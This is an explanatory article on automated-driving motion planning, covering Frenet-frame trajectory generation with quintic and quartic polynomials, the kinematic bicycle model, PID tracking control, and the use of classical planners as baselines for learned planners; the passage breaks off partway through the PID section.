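# Frenet trajectory planning and PID control in automated driving, and their use as safety baselines for learned planners

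## What do the planner and the controller do in a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, the planner is the software that works out where the car should be over the next few seconds, and the controller is the software that operates the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows that plan. Frenet planning and PID control are well-known textbook methods for these two tasks. A Frenet planner describes the car's motion by its distance along the road and its sideways offset from a reference line, usually the lane centre. It generates many candidate motions and picks the safe one with the best score. A PID controller corrects the car according to its present error, its accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

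Much current research replaces hand-written planners with neural networks trained on driving data. Researchers still compare these learned planners with the older methods, and many learned planners still depend on a PID controller to move the car.

### From sensors to steering

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) divides a typical self-driving car's decision-making into four levels. A route planner picks the roads. A behavioural layer picks the manoeuvre, such as staying in lane or turning right. A motion planner computes the movement, and a feedback controller carries it out. The boundaries vary between systems, and "planner" often covers both middle levels.

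Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a two-way street. Another car is parked in its lane 20 m ahead, and a third is approaching in the opposite lane.

Perception takes in camera images and, in many cars, lidar and radar measurements. It outputs the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects around the car, and the area where the car can drive. It represents the parked car as a box 20 m ahead with a speed of zero. All of these values are estimates, and their errors carry over to the later stages.

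Prediction forecasts a series of future positions for each object, such as the oncoming car. For the parked car, these positions are all the same. Identifying a parked car is harder than it looks, because a stationary vehicle may only be waiting in traffic, and driving around it would then be a mistake. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), the software does not automatically route around a stopped vehicle that is centred in the lane and aligned with it, because that vehicle might be queueing. It treats any other standing vehicle as an obstacle to avoid.

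The planner receives the scene, the forecasts, the car's own motion and an instruction from the route planner. In Look's experiments, these inputs are forecasts reaching 6 seconds ahead, a map of the predicted drivable area, the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a command to go left, right or straight. The planner outputs six waypoints spaced half a second apart. To get past the parked car, the waypoints might describe slowing down, letting the oncoming car through and then passing on the left.

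The controller receives the waypoints together with the car's measured position and speed. It returns a steering angle and a throttle or brake command.

Each waypoint has a time as well as a position, so together the waypoints describe a trajectory rather than just a path. Paden and colleagues define a path as a function σ(α) that gives the car's position and heading as α runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, without specifying its speed. A trajectory π(t) gives the position and heading at each time t from 0 to T. Two cars that follow the same curve around the parked car, one at 3 m/s and the other at 10 m/s, share a path but have different trajectories, and perhaps only one of them meets the oncoming car.

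T is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead in time the plan reaches. Six waypoints spaced half a second apart give a horizon of 3 seconds. At 10 m/s such a plan extends 30 m, past the parked car, but at 5 m/s it extends only 15 m and stops short of it. The car therefore drives only the beginning of each plan before the planner computes a new one from fresh measurements, which is called replanning. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to simulated test drives, the planner replans every 0.1 seconds.

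Between plans, the controller relies on feedback. It measures the result of its last command and uses the remaining error to set the next one. Cruise control works this way. When a hill slows the car, the controller measures a speed below the chosen one and adds power, without needing any information about the hill.

### The kinematic bicycle model

Planners and simulators must calculate where a steering command will take the car. The most common simple model for this is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels as one fixed wheel. "Kinematic" means that the model describes motion without calculating forces.

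Take the middle of the rear axle as the car's position (x, y). Let θ be the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle of the front wheel, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and a the acceleration along the road. Then:

- Position: dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ
- Heading: dθ/dt = (v / L) tan δ
- Speed: dv/dt = a

In the position equations, the car moves in the direction it is pointing and cannot slide sideways. In the heading equation, it turns faster when it drives faster or steers harder. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) uses a wheelbase of 2.9 m. A car with that wheelbase, driving at 10 m/s with a steering angle of 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees), changes heading by about 20 degrees per second and follows a circle with a radius of about 29 m.

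The model ignores tyre slip. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the model is usable while sideways acceleration stays below half of what the friction between tyre and road allows. The turn just described produces about 3.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient near 1, the limit is about 4.9 m/s², so the model is reliable. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, the limit falls to about 2.5 m/s², and the same turn exceeds it. A planner that still uses the model beyond this limit can command a swerve that the car cannot perform. To prevent this, *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) derives a limit for the planner by comparing the steering angles that the bicycle model and a much more detailed vehicle model need on the same curves.

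The model also has no actuator delay, so the front wheel takes its new angle the instant the command arrives. A real steering system takes time to respond. At 10 m/s, a car with a lag of 0.2 seconds travels 2 m before the steering responds. Paden and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the command sets the steering rate, within a limit, instead of the angle. This prevents sudden jumps in the steering angle but does not account for a pure delay, and the extra variable makes planning harder.

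These omissions also affect some test results. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark. Its standard simulated car is a kinematic bicycle model, so the tyres never slip, whatever the planned trajectory.

### Classical, learned, hybrid and end-to-end systems

In a classical planner, engineers write the rules, the cost function and the search method. Karnchanachari and colleagues say the cost function is the difficult part, because it is hard to write down what makes driving human-like, and teams spend a great deal of effort on tuning. A learned planner instead gets its behaviour from training, either by imitating recorded human drivers or by trial and error in simulation. A well-known weakness of imitation is that small mistakes carry the car into situations the human drivers never got into, where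 the training data offers little guidance and the next mistake is likely to be larger.

Hybrid planners use both classical and learned components to determine the trajectory. A classical method may generate candidates for a learned model to score, or an optimiser may correct a learned model's plan. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the optimiser keeps the last waypoint that the network predicts and recalculates the ones before it.

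"End-to-end" describes how much of the system developers train together, so the term overlaps with the others. An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, and its developers train it as a whole for that final task. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many current models still produce recognisable intermediate results, such as object lists and lane maps. UniAD, an influential end-to-end model from 2023, has separate modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, so Look could remove its planner and leave the rest running. UniAD also uses optimisation, in a final planning step that moves waypoints away from where the model predicts other vehicles will be. A learned planner that takes a ready-made list of objects as input is not end-to-end.

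### Why learned planners still use hand-written controllers

A neural network can output steering and pedal commands directly, as early systems did. Most current models output waypoints, which a controller converts into steering and pedal commands.

One reason is that recorded trajectories are less noisy training data than recorded pedal and steering movements and reflect the driver's intention more consistently, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). Waypoints are also easier to inspect. Software can check them against the parked car's position before the self-driving car moves, whereas checking "steer 4 degrees left" also requires the car's speed and a model of its response. Some benchmarks accept only waypoints, which gives developers another reason to use them.

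The arrangement is more a convention than a necessity. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues train networks that output controls, run those controls through a vehicle model to obtain waypoints, and compare the waypoints with recorded driving. Their networks match or outperform waypoint-based ones on several benchmarks. Hand-written control is still common in new work, however. The driving model in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses one PID controller for steering and another for speed. Both are taken from an earlier system, with one steering parameter reduced slightly because the car was oversteering.

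A controller can greatly change how the car drives. In *Lao Siji*, the simulator's controller matched the planned positions as closely as it could, with no penalty on steering. When the raw plan required harder braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller steered to make up the difference and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes. To prevent it, *Lao Siji* kept the planned path but recalculated its timing to stay within braking limits.

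Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a subtler problem in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the driving simulator CARLA. Its default PID controller compares the steering angle that the model's waypoints imply with the angle towards the next point on the route, and uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. This can cancel a planned swerve around a parked car, but it can also correct the steering of a model that steers badly. When the researchers switched this behaviour off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of VAD, a similar model, barely changed. Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop that large suggests that the controller had been doing much of UniAD's steering.

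### What a test can show

An open-loop test compares planned motion with a recorded drive, and the plan never moves the car. Suppose a recording shows a human driver passing a parked car with a metre to spare, and the planner proposes to pass 40 cm closer. The test records an error of 40 cm, but the next frame still starts from the human driver's position, so the deviation has no effect on what follows. The test can also penalise good driving. If the human waited behind the parked car, a planner that safely goes around it scores badly.

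In a closed-loop test, the car executes the plan and the next input depends on the result. If the plan takes the car 40 cm closer to a parked car, the next camera image comes from that position, and two more drifts of the same size cause a collision. Closed-loop testing is much closer to real driving, though how close depends on the quality of the simulator and on how other traffic behaves. If the other cars only replay their recorded movements, the test car can brake for the parked car and be hit from behind by a car that had no reason to slow down in the recording.

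Privileged perception means that a simulator gives the planner exact object positions and maps instead of sensor-based estimates. If a hedge hides most of the parked car, a camera-based system may detect it late or misjudge its position, whereas a privileged planner has the exact position from the start. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives its planners exact information about road users, lanes, traffic-light states and speed limits. nuPlan comes close to this with real recordings, because its developers labelled the objects afterwards, using later frames that no car would have had at the time.

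The two questions are independent, and Look's experiments cover three of the combinations:

| Benchmark | What Look's planners read | Does the plan move the car? |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (recorded drives) | UniAD's estimates from camera images | No |
| nuPlan (simulation from recorded drives) | Near-exact objects and a detailed map | Yes |
| HUGSIM (photorealistic simulation) | UniAD's estimates from rendered images | Yes |

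### Baseline, reference and fallback

Simple components such as Frenet planners and PID controllers have three different roles in safety discussions, and people often mistakenly treat evidence for one role as evidence for another.

A baseline is a simple system that researchers compare with another system. It doesn't have to drive well to be useful. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6 on the same ten routes, within five points of UniAD and VAD under the default controller. Its score shows that those routes reveal little about the two models. A stronger baseline can show which part of a system is at fault. In one of Look's scenes, a car stands 20 m ahead. UniAD's planner drives into it, but a textbook planner using the same perception output passes it on the left. That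 output contained the information needed to avoid the crash, so the fault lies with UniAD's planner.

A reference for acceptable driving is used to judge behaviour and never has to control a car. An illustrative rule might be that a careful driver reacts within one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². From 10 m/s, that driver stops in a little over 18 m, so hitting a car parked 20 m ahead counts as an avoidable crash. From 11 m/s, the stopping distance is about 21 m, so the crash counts as unavoidable. Because these judgements depend on the assumed reaction time and braking, a reference has to be readable enough for people to see its assumptions and argue about them.

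A fallback is a simpler system inside the car that takes over when a monitor rejects the main system's output. Guan and colleagues give cautious braking and rule-based lane keeping as examples. A fallback can be worse than the main planner on average but still be useful if it works in the situations where the main planner fails. It also adds risks, since a monitor that triggers too easily can leave the car stuck or make it brake abruptly in front of following traffic. A high score with privileged perception is weak evidence that a planner would make a good fallback, because in the car the fallback may have to use the same perception output as the main planner. If perception misses a parked car, both will plan to drive through it.

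## How does a Frenet planner generate and choose a trajectory?

*Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler, Kammel and Thrun, 2010) describes the version of Frenet planning that several open-source planners still follow. Werling and his colleagues wanted a planner that could handle motorway traffic. Simple rules and cautious estimates had been enough for the simplified traffic of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US competition for driverless cars, but in dense or fast traffic such rules performed poorly and sometimes caused accidents.

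Their planner works in five steps:

1. Express the car's position and motion in Frenet coordinates.
2. Set up a grid of possible end states, with different offsets, speeds or positions, and durations.
3. Connect the current state to each end state with a polynomial.
4. Discard candidates that accelerate too hard, turn too tightly or hit something.
5. Send the cheapest remaining candidate to the tracking controller, then start again a fraction of a second later.

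### Frenet coordinates

Frenet coordinates replace the map's x and y with the distance s along the reference line and the offset d, which is positive to the left. The conversion to a map position is

x = r(s) + d·n(s)

Here x is the car's position on the map, r(s) is the point on the reference line at distance s, and n(s) is the unit vector that points left at a right angle to the line.

Suppose a road bends left with a radius of 50 m, and a car is parked in the middle of the lane, 20 m further along the bend. Its Frenet coordinates are (20, 0), and the second coordinate, d, is its sideways offset from the middle of the lane, so a value of zero shows that it blocks the lane. On a map aligned with the self-driving car, the parked car is 19.5 m ahead and 3.9 m to the left, which could be mistaken for a position out of the way. Frenet coordinates also make staying in lane simple to describe,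 as keeping d near zero.

To go from the map to Frenet coordinates, the planner looks for the point on the reference line nearest to the car. Straight lines and circular arcs have an exact formula for this. Other curves need a numerical search, which is fast. The planner then converts the car's motion as well. If κ is the curvature of the reference line (one divided by the radius of the bend), v_s the rate at which s changes and v_d the rate at which d changes, the car's actual speed v follows from

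v² = (1 − κd)²·v_s² + v_d²

The factor (1 − κd) accounts for the inside of a bend being shorter than the outside. A car that keeps 2 m to the left of the line in the 50 m bend has κd = 0.04, so it travels 9.6 m for every 10 m that s increases. The conversion fails where κd reaches 1, at the centre of the bend's circle.

The conversion also requires a smooth reference line. The planned curvature depends on the line's curvature and on how fast that curvature changes, so a line with abrupt changes produces abrupt steering. *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the line first, because raw map data is rarely smooth enough. An optimiser pulls each map point towards the midpoint of its two neighbours, while a limit on how far each point may move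 keeps the line close to the original. Smoothing 300 m of road took 20 milliseconds on average. The result depends only on the map, so software can also do the smoothing in advance.

### Moving sideways

Werling and colleagues began with a description of good driving. A car that is away from its lane centre should return to it, with a sensible compromise between comfort and the time this takes. They measured discomfort by jerk and wrote the compromise as a cost:

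C = k_j·J + k_t·T + k_d·d₁²

J is the squared sideways jerk added up over the movement, T is the duration, and d₁ is the final offset from the reference line. The weights k_j, k_t and k_d set how much each term matters. A high k_j gives gentle, slow movements, a high k_t gives quick ones, and a high k_d penalizes finishing away from the reference line. The cost function does not include the car's forward speed, so a lane change takes as long at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s.

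The planner combines several end offsets with several durations and calculates one movement for each pair, rather than solving directly for the best movement. Every movement ends with zero sideways speed and zero sideways acceleration, so the car finishes parallel to the reference line.

For each pair, the movement with the least squared jerk is a quintic, a polynomial of degree five. Its six coefficients are just enough to match the position, speed and acceleration at both the start and the end.

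The quintic has the lowest integrated squared jerk of any smooth movement that meets the same conditions. To prove this, let p be the quintic and p + e any other such movement. The difference e must have zero position, speed and acceleration at both ends. The integrated squared jerk of p + e equals that of p, plus that of e, plus twice the integral of the product of their jerks. Integrating this product by parts three times leaves terms containing the end values of e and its first two derivatives, which are zero, and an integral containing the sixth derivative of p, which is zero because p has degree five. The integrated squared jerk of p + e therefore exceeds that of p by exactly that of e.

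The time and offset terms in the cost do not change this result, because they are the same for every trajectory shape with a given duration and end offset. Only the jerk is left to minimise.

### Moving along the road

The planner treats movement along the road as a separate problem, with a cost that depends on the task. For following another car, merging and stopping, the car has to reach a particular place, so the cost is

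C = k_j·J + k_t·T + k_s·(s₁ − s_target)²

where J now measures jerk along the road and s₁ is the car's position at the end. For stopping at a red light, the target is the stop line, with zero speed and acceleration. For merging, it is the midpoint between two cars in the other lane, so that the car draws level with the gap before moving into it.

When the car is following another, its target is a moving point behind the car in front. The distance to that point is a fixed distance plus a time gap multiplied by the front car's speed. With a fixed distance of 3 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, a car following one that is driving at 10 m/s should be 18 m back. The planner assumes that the car in front will keep its current acceleration. If that car is braking at 1 m/s², its speed after 4 s will be 6 m/s and the required gap will be 12 m. The target speed will then be 7.5 m/s, which is 1.5 m/s faster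 than the car in front, because the required gap is still shrinking.

On an open road there is no particular place to reach, only a speed to hold:

C = k_j·J + k_t·T + k_v·(v₁ − v_target)²

Here v₁ is the speed at the end. The best movements are now quartics, polynomials of degree four. In the argument above, e had to be zero at the end because the end position was fixed. When the end position is free, integration by parts leaves an extra term, the fifth derivative of p times the end value of e. This term is zero for every possible e only if the fifth derivative is zero, which removes the highest power from the quintic. The start position, speed and acceleration and the end speed and acceleration determine the five remaining coefficients.

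Fixing the end position as well as the end speed would make the ride less smooth. If a car speeds up from 10 to 14 m/s in 3 s, starting and ending with no acceleration, a quartic that leaves the end position free takes it 36 m with a squared jerk of 7.1. A quintic that makes the same change of speed but has to finish at 39 m has a squared jerk of 33.8.

More than one task can be active at once, for example when a car holds its speed while monitoring the distance to the car ahead. The planner then finds the best trajectory for each task and picks the one with the lowest initial jerk along the road. Jerk towards braking counts as negative, so this rule favours the more cautious task.

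### From many candidates to one trajectory

The planner first removes movements that exceed its acceleration limits. Werling and colleagues set these limits conservatively to leave the tracking controller some room for corrections. The planner then combines every remaining sideways movement with every remaining movement along the road.

The number of combinations grows quickly as the planner samples more values. *SPACeR* (2025) lists ten Frenet planners with different settings. The standard one samples 10 offsets, 5 speeds and 3 durations, which makes 150 combinations, while a faster variant samples 5 offsets, 3 speeds and 2 durations, which makes 30.

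The planner converts each combination to map coordinates and rejects any that turns more tightly than the car can. For each remaining trajectory, it computes a total cost, which is a weighted sum of the sideways cost and the cost along the road. The planner then chooses the collision-free trajectory with the lowest total cost.

The 2010 design checks for collisions as a yes-or-no condition. Werling and colleagues added a safety margin around the car instead of a penalty for being near obstacles, because they found that such penalties complicate tuning and make behaviour unpredictable. The margin grows slightly for later points in the trajectory, so the planner initially aims to pass an obstacle with extra room. The required room shrinks as the car gets closer, so small errors in the forecast are less likely to make the plan suddenly invalid.

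Checking for collisions only at separate moments could miss one that happens between them. Werling co-wrote a follow-up paper, *On-line trajectory generation for safe and optimal vehicle motion planning* (Althoff, Buss and colleagues, 2012), that largely solves this problem with an algebraic check in road coordinates that covers the time between samples. A trajectory can also be free of collisions until its last moment but leave the car in a state where a crash is unavoidable, so the planner tests for such states beyond the planning horizon. The paper demonstrates both additions in simulation.

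### A worked lane change

Suppose a car is driving at a steady 10 m/s in the right-hand lane of a straight road and has to move to the left-hand lane, whose centre is 3.5 m away. The planner makes the centre of the left lane its reference line, so the car starts at d = −3.5 m and should end at d = 0. With no sideways speed or acceleration at either end, the quintic is

d(t) = −3.5 + 3.5·(10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵), where u = t/T

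Its squared jerk is J = 720·3.5²/T⁵ = 8820/T⁵, so a 4 s lane change has J = 8.61. With k_j = 0.1, k_t = 1 and k_d = 1, its cost is 0.1 × 8.61 + 4 = 4.86.

The table gives the cost for three durations and three end offsets:

| Duration | Ends on the lane centre | Ends 0.5 m short | Ends 1 m short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 6.63 | 5.92 | 5.85 |
| 4 s | **4.86** | 4.88 | 5.44 |
| 5 s | 5.28 | 5.46 | 6.14 |

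The planner chooses the 4-second change to the lane centre because it has the lowest total cost. The 3-second version has too much jerk, and the 5-second version's extra time adds more to the total than its smoother motion removes. Sideways acceleration peaks at 2.25 m/s² in the 3-second version, 1.26 m/s² in the 4-second version and 0.81 m/s² in the 5-second version. An acceleration limit of 2 m/s² would have ruled out the 3-second version before the planner compared costs.

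The grid happens to contain a nearly optimal duration here. If the duration could take any value, the best would be 4.05 s, which would lower the cost by only 0.002. The best duration is also not very sensitive to the weights. Multiplying the jerk weight by ten raises it only to about 5.9 s, because J falls so steeply as T grows.

Now suppose a faster car is coming up in the left-hand lane. It drives at 15 m/s, and its centre is 5.5 m behind the centre of the self-driving car. The planner counts a collision whenever the two centres are less than 5 m apart along the road and less than 2 m apart sideways. These distances include the safety margin. After 2.1 s, the centres are again at least 5 m apart along the road.

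The planner rejects the 4-second candidate because it comes within 2 m sideways of the other car after 1.85 s, while that car is still alongside. It also rejects the candidate that ends 0.5 m short of the lane centre, which gets that close after 2 s, and all three 3-second candidates. The 5-second change to the lane centre does not get that close until 2.31 s, when the other car has passed. The planner chooses it because its cost of 5.28 is the lowest of the four remaining candidates.

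The car thus lets the other one through without an explicit rule about giving way. A full planner would also generate versions of each candidate that speed up or slow down, and one of those might have a lower cost.

### Low speeds

At higher speeds, the planner can choose the sideways movement and the movement along the road independently. This stops working at low speeds because a car cannot move sideways without rolling forwards. At 10 m/s, the 4-second lane change needs a turning radius of about 80 m at its tightest point. At 2 m/s, the same sideways movement has to fit into 8 m of road and needs a radius of about 3.6 m, which is tighter than the 5 m or so that an ordinary sedan can manage, according to Zhang and colleagues. If the car brakes to a halt halfway through the lane change, it would have to slide sideways while standing still to follow d(t).

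Most candidates would therefore fail the curvature check. Below a certain speed, the planner of Werling and colleagues makes the offset depend on distance instead of time, so d(t) becomes d(s). When s stops changing, so does d, and the shape of the path no longer depends on how fast the car drives it. The cost has the same form as before:

C = k_j·J_s + k_t·S + k_d·d₁²

S is the length of road the movement covers, and J_s is the integral of the squared third derivative of d with respect to s over that length. By the same argument as before, the best curves d(s) are quintic polynomials in s.

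### Keeping to the earlier plan

If a planner starts from scratch every tenth of a second and each new plan differs slightly from the last, the car may overshoot the lane centre or never quite settle on it. Werling and colleagues wanted temporal consistency, which means that the planner keeps to its earlier plan when nothing has changed.

The planner relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the rest of the problem. In the lane change without the other car, after the first second, finishing on schedule in 3 more seconds has a remaining cost of 3.60, compared with 4.26 for taking 4 more seconds and 10.10 for taking 2. The original plan therefore still has the lowest cost. If a better continuation existed, the planner could have joined it to the first second of driving to make a better plan than the original.

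This works only if the new candidates still include the old plan. The end times are therefore fixed points in time, not durations counted from the present. If the planner always tried durations of exactly 3, 4 and 5 s, then 0.1 s into the manoeuvre its candidates would end at 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1 s, and a plan originally due to end at 4 s would be missing. The candidates must also come from a family of curves that contains the optimal movement. Many earlier planners used families that did not, so the chosen trajectory could shift a little with every cycle.

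Each new plan starts from the point the previous plan had reached rather than from the car's measured position. This keeps measurement noise out of the plan, but only the tracking controller corrects the difference between the planned and measured positions, so the planner depends on it to keep the car close to the plan.

The guarantee holds only when no obstacle or physical limit affects the choice. When an obstacle blocks the best candidate, the planner searches only the remaining polynomials, although the best possible movement may have a different shape. Werling and colleagues gave the example of a car boxed in by moving cars on all four sides. It has to copy their motion exactly, which a single quintic may not be able to do.

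### What the 2010 experiments tested

Werling and colleagues ran a first version of the planner, without obstacles, on Junior, Stanford's self-driving car. The planner made a new plan every 100 milliseconds. The car returned smoothly to the centre line and the desired speed, and kept to its earlier plans as intended.

The researchers tested obstacle avoidance only in simulation because they considered the motorway scenario too risky for a real car. The simulated car had to follow the middle lane at 5 m/s above the average traffic speed, with forecasts of the other cars' movements up to 3 s ahead. The researchers switched off the behavioural layer, which would normally keep the car out of critical situations. With roughly equal weights on the two costs, the car stayed behind the vehicle in front. When they gave the sideways cost much less weight to provoke overtaking, the car passed slower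 vehicles by steering, accelerating and braking together, at times recklessly.

These experiments showed that the method runs in real time and can find gaps between moving cars. They provided very little evidence about its safety in traffic, because they used only one simulated scenario and did not compare the method with another planner.

### Sampling compared with continuous optimisation

A sampling planner can only choose from the trajectories in its grid. In the example with the faster car, a 4.6 s lane change to the lane centre would also have avoided a collision, at a cost of 5.03 instead of 5.28, but the planner did not evaluate it because the grid contained only whole-second durations. A finer grid would help but would take longer to evaluate.

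Using a single quintic also limits the shapes a trajectory can take. If a car starts and ends driving along the lane centre, the quintic is a straight line, so no single candidate can swing around a parked car and come back. The planner has to move out with one plan and return with a later one. In *A Multi-Stage Time-Variant Motion Planner for Agile Autonomous Driving Maneuvers*, Langmann, Kohl and colleagues keep the sampling approach but join several segments into a tree of possible manoeuvres.

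Continuous optimisation adjusts the whole curve instead. In Apollo's path planner, Zhang and colleagues describe the path by its offset and the offset's first two derivatives at every half metre, which gives about 900 adjustable numbers over 150 m of road. The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of squared terms that penalise distance from the lane centre, sideways movement and, optionally, closeness to obstacles. The path must stay inside a corridor that excludes parked cars and other static obstacles. A single plan can weave between several obstacles, and the optimisation took 15 milliseconds on average. The optimiser found a path in every one of more than 200 artificial scenarios, but this is little evidence of how safely a car would drive the path, especially since a separate step plans the speed and deals with moving traffic.

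This is a quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly because its costs are quadratic and its limits are linear, so any local optimum is also a global one. This no longer holds when a car is parked in the middle of the road. Passing on the left and passing on the right may both be good solutions, but averaging the two can produce a path through the car. The planner therefore has to choose a side before it runs the optimiser.

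*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) solved this by combining the two approaches. The planner places rows of sample points ahead of the car, connects them with quintic polynomials and searches for the chain that minimises a cost function. This rough path determines on which side the car passes each obstacle. A quadratic programme then finds a smooth path within a corridor around the rough one.

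To save time, the Apollo planner also handles path and speed one after the other. With 100 possible paths and 100 speed profiles, it examines 200 items for each obstacle instead of 10,000 pairs. However, path and speed depend on each other. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a car driving at 10 m/s would meet an oncoming vehicle 40 m ahead, so the path planner moves it aside there. The speed planner then slows the car, which shifts the meeting point to 30 m, and the path planner has to start again. A sampling planner that tests complete trajectories avoids this replanning because each candidate already has both a path and a speed.

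Fan and colleagues reported a total planning time below 100 milliseconds. By May 2018, Baidu's cars had driven about 68,000 km with this planner. That distance is evidence of practical use, but without a crash or intervention rate, it does not show how well the planner drove.

A sampling planner can also apply rules of any form because it only has to test finished trajectories, whereas a quadratic programme needs every limit to be linear. The exact formula for the path's curvature in Frenet coordinates is complicated, so Zhang and colleagues had to simplify it by assuming that the car is nearly parallel to the reference line.

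Nonlinear optimisers can use exact formulas but find solutions less reliably. One common approach is model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a short horizon and carries out only the first command. *Parameterization Approach of the Frenet Transformation for Model Predictive Control* (Reiter and Diehl, 2021) tested it in Frenet coordinates on a time-optimal racing task with 40 starting positions. With the road's centre line as the reference, the solver failed in 40% of cases. With a reference line designed to suit the solver, it never failed, and the mean solution time fell from 611 to 471 milliseconds. Both times are far too long for planning ten times a second, though the 9 s horizon was unusually long.

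Frenet coordinates also make other vehicles harder to represent, because straightening a bend distorts a car's rectangular shape. *Frenet-Cartesian Model Representations for Automotive Obstacle Avoidance within Nonlinear MPC* (Reiter, Nurkanović and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses both coordinate systems in one optimization problem, with road-related cost terms in Frenet coordinates and other vehicles in map coordinates.

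Some engineers have stopped planning in Frenet coordinates. *Optimal Vehicle Trajectory Planning for Static Obstacle Avoidance using Nonlinear Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that optimises the trajectory directly in map coordinates, where the car's physical limits are easy to write down. The method computes a 6-second trajectory in about 10 milliseconds on a desktop processor and 20 milliseconds on a computer made for cars. It handles only static obstacles, and a later step adjusts the speed for moving ones. Planning without Frenet coordinates can evidently be fast, provided that the optimiser starts from a good first guess.

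### FRENETIX, a modern open implementation

*FRENETIX* (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source planner that follows the 2010 method closely. It samples offsets, speeds and durations, uses quintic polynomials for sideways motion and quartic polynomials for motion along the road, and combines the two sets. CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios and planning tools, offers another open planner based on the 2010 paper. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses FRENETIX to drive the simulated vehicles in automatically generated test scenarios. FRENETIX is deterministic, so the same scenario with the same settings always gives the same result.

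FRENETIX first removes candidates that exceed the car's limits on acceleration, curvature, rate of change of curvature or turning rate. It then calculates the cost of each remaining candidate and sorts them from lowest to highest. Collision checks are slow, so it runs them last, starting with the lowest-cost candidate and stopping as soon as one is free of collisions and stays on the road. To avoid missing a collision between two time steps, it checks a box that encloses the car's positions at both.

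If every candidate fails, the planner selects the one with the lowest risk, calculated from the probability of a collision and the harm to either party. If it has no forecasts, it brakes to a stop and keeps its current lateral offset, so that the tyres' grip is available for braking.

FRENETIX departs most from the 2010 design in its costs, which can include penalties for being near obstacles and for the probability of a collision. Werling and colleagues had avoided such penalties. Trauth and colleagues tested their effect in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. A higher weight on collision probability made the car leave more room as it passed, but a high weight on distance to obstacles made it stay behind the slower vehicle. The penalties allow degrees of caution that a yes-or-no check does not, but the second result supports the earlier concern about tuning.

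Trauth and colleagues measured the time needed to generate candidates, check them against the car's limits and calculate their costs. They used a fast desktop processor, and the times exclude collision checks:

| Candidates | C++, one core | C++, parallel | Python, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 ms | 3.3 ms | 125 ms |
| 800 | 29 ms | 7.9 ms | 215 ms |
| 3,500 | 98 ms | 30 ms | 590 ms |
| 13,000 | 662 ms | 112 ms | 1,819 ms |
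| 90,000 | 5,520 ms | 717 ms | 10,986 ms |

If the planner produces a new plan every 100 milliseconds, the parallel C++ version can evaluate 3,500 candidate trajectories and still have most of the cycle left for collision checks. The parallel Python version cannot evaluate even 50 within 100 milliseconds, because starting parallel processes in Python takes longer than the calculation itself. On a single core, the Python version evaluates 50 in 36 milliseconds.

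Trauth and colleagues also ran the planner in 1,750 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, using the same settings throughout and no tuning. It solved 1,539 (88%), collided in 143, found no feasible solution in 39 and ran out of time in 29. They attribute around 40% of the collisions to wrong forecasts or to other vehicles being at fault, and the remaining 85 or so mainly to missing features and poor tuning. The 8% collision rate cannot be compared with accident rates on the road because the scenarios include many difficult situations, but it does show that an untuned Frenet planner is far from a finished driving system.

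Trauth and colleagues installed FRENETIX in EDGAR, a Volkswagen research van, and ran it on a test track. The van accelerated from a standstill, drove into a bend and braked there. Its speed usually stayed within 0.025 m/s of the plan, and its sideways position within a couple of centimetres. Its position along the road was off by up to about half a metre. The researchers had not tuned the tracking controller to the van or the planner, and they expect more frequent replanning to reduce the error.

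## How does PID control make the car follow the trajectory?

Many times a second, the tracking controller compares the car's measured motion with the trajectory and sends corrections to the steering, throttle and brakes. A PID controller works from a single number, the error, which is the planned value minus the measured one. If the planned speed is 10 m/s and the measured speed is 9.4 m/s, the speed error is 0.6 m/s. Driving software usually runs two PID controllers, one for speed and one for steering.

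### The PID law

If e(t) is the error at time t, the controller's output is

u(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated since the controller started, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d.

Software works in steps of length Δt, so it replaces the integral with a running sum and the derivative with a difference:

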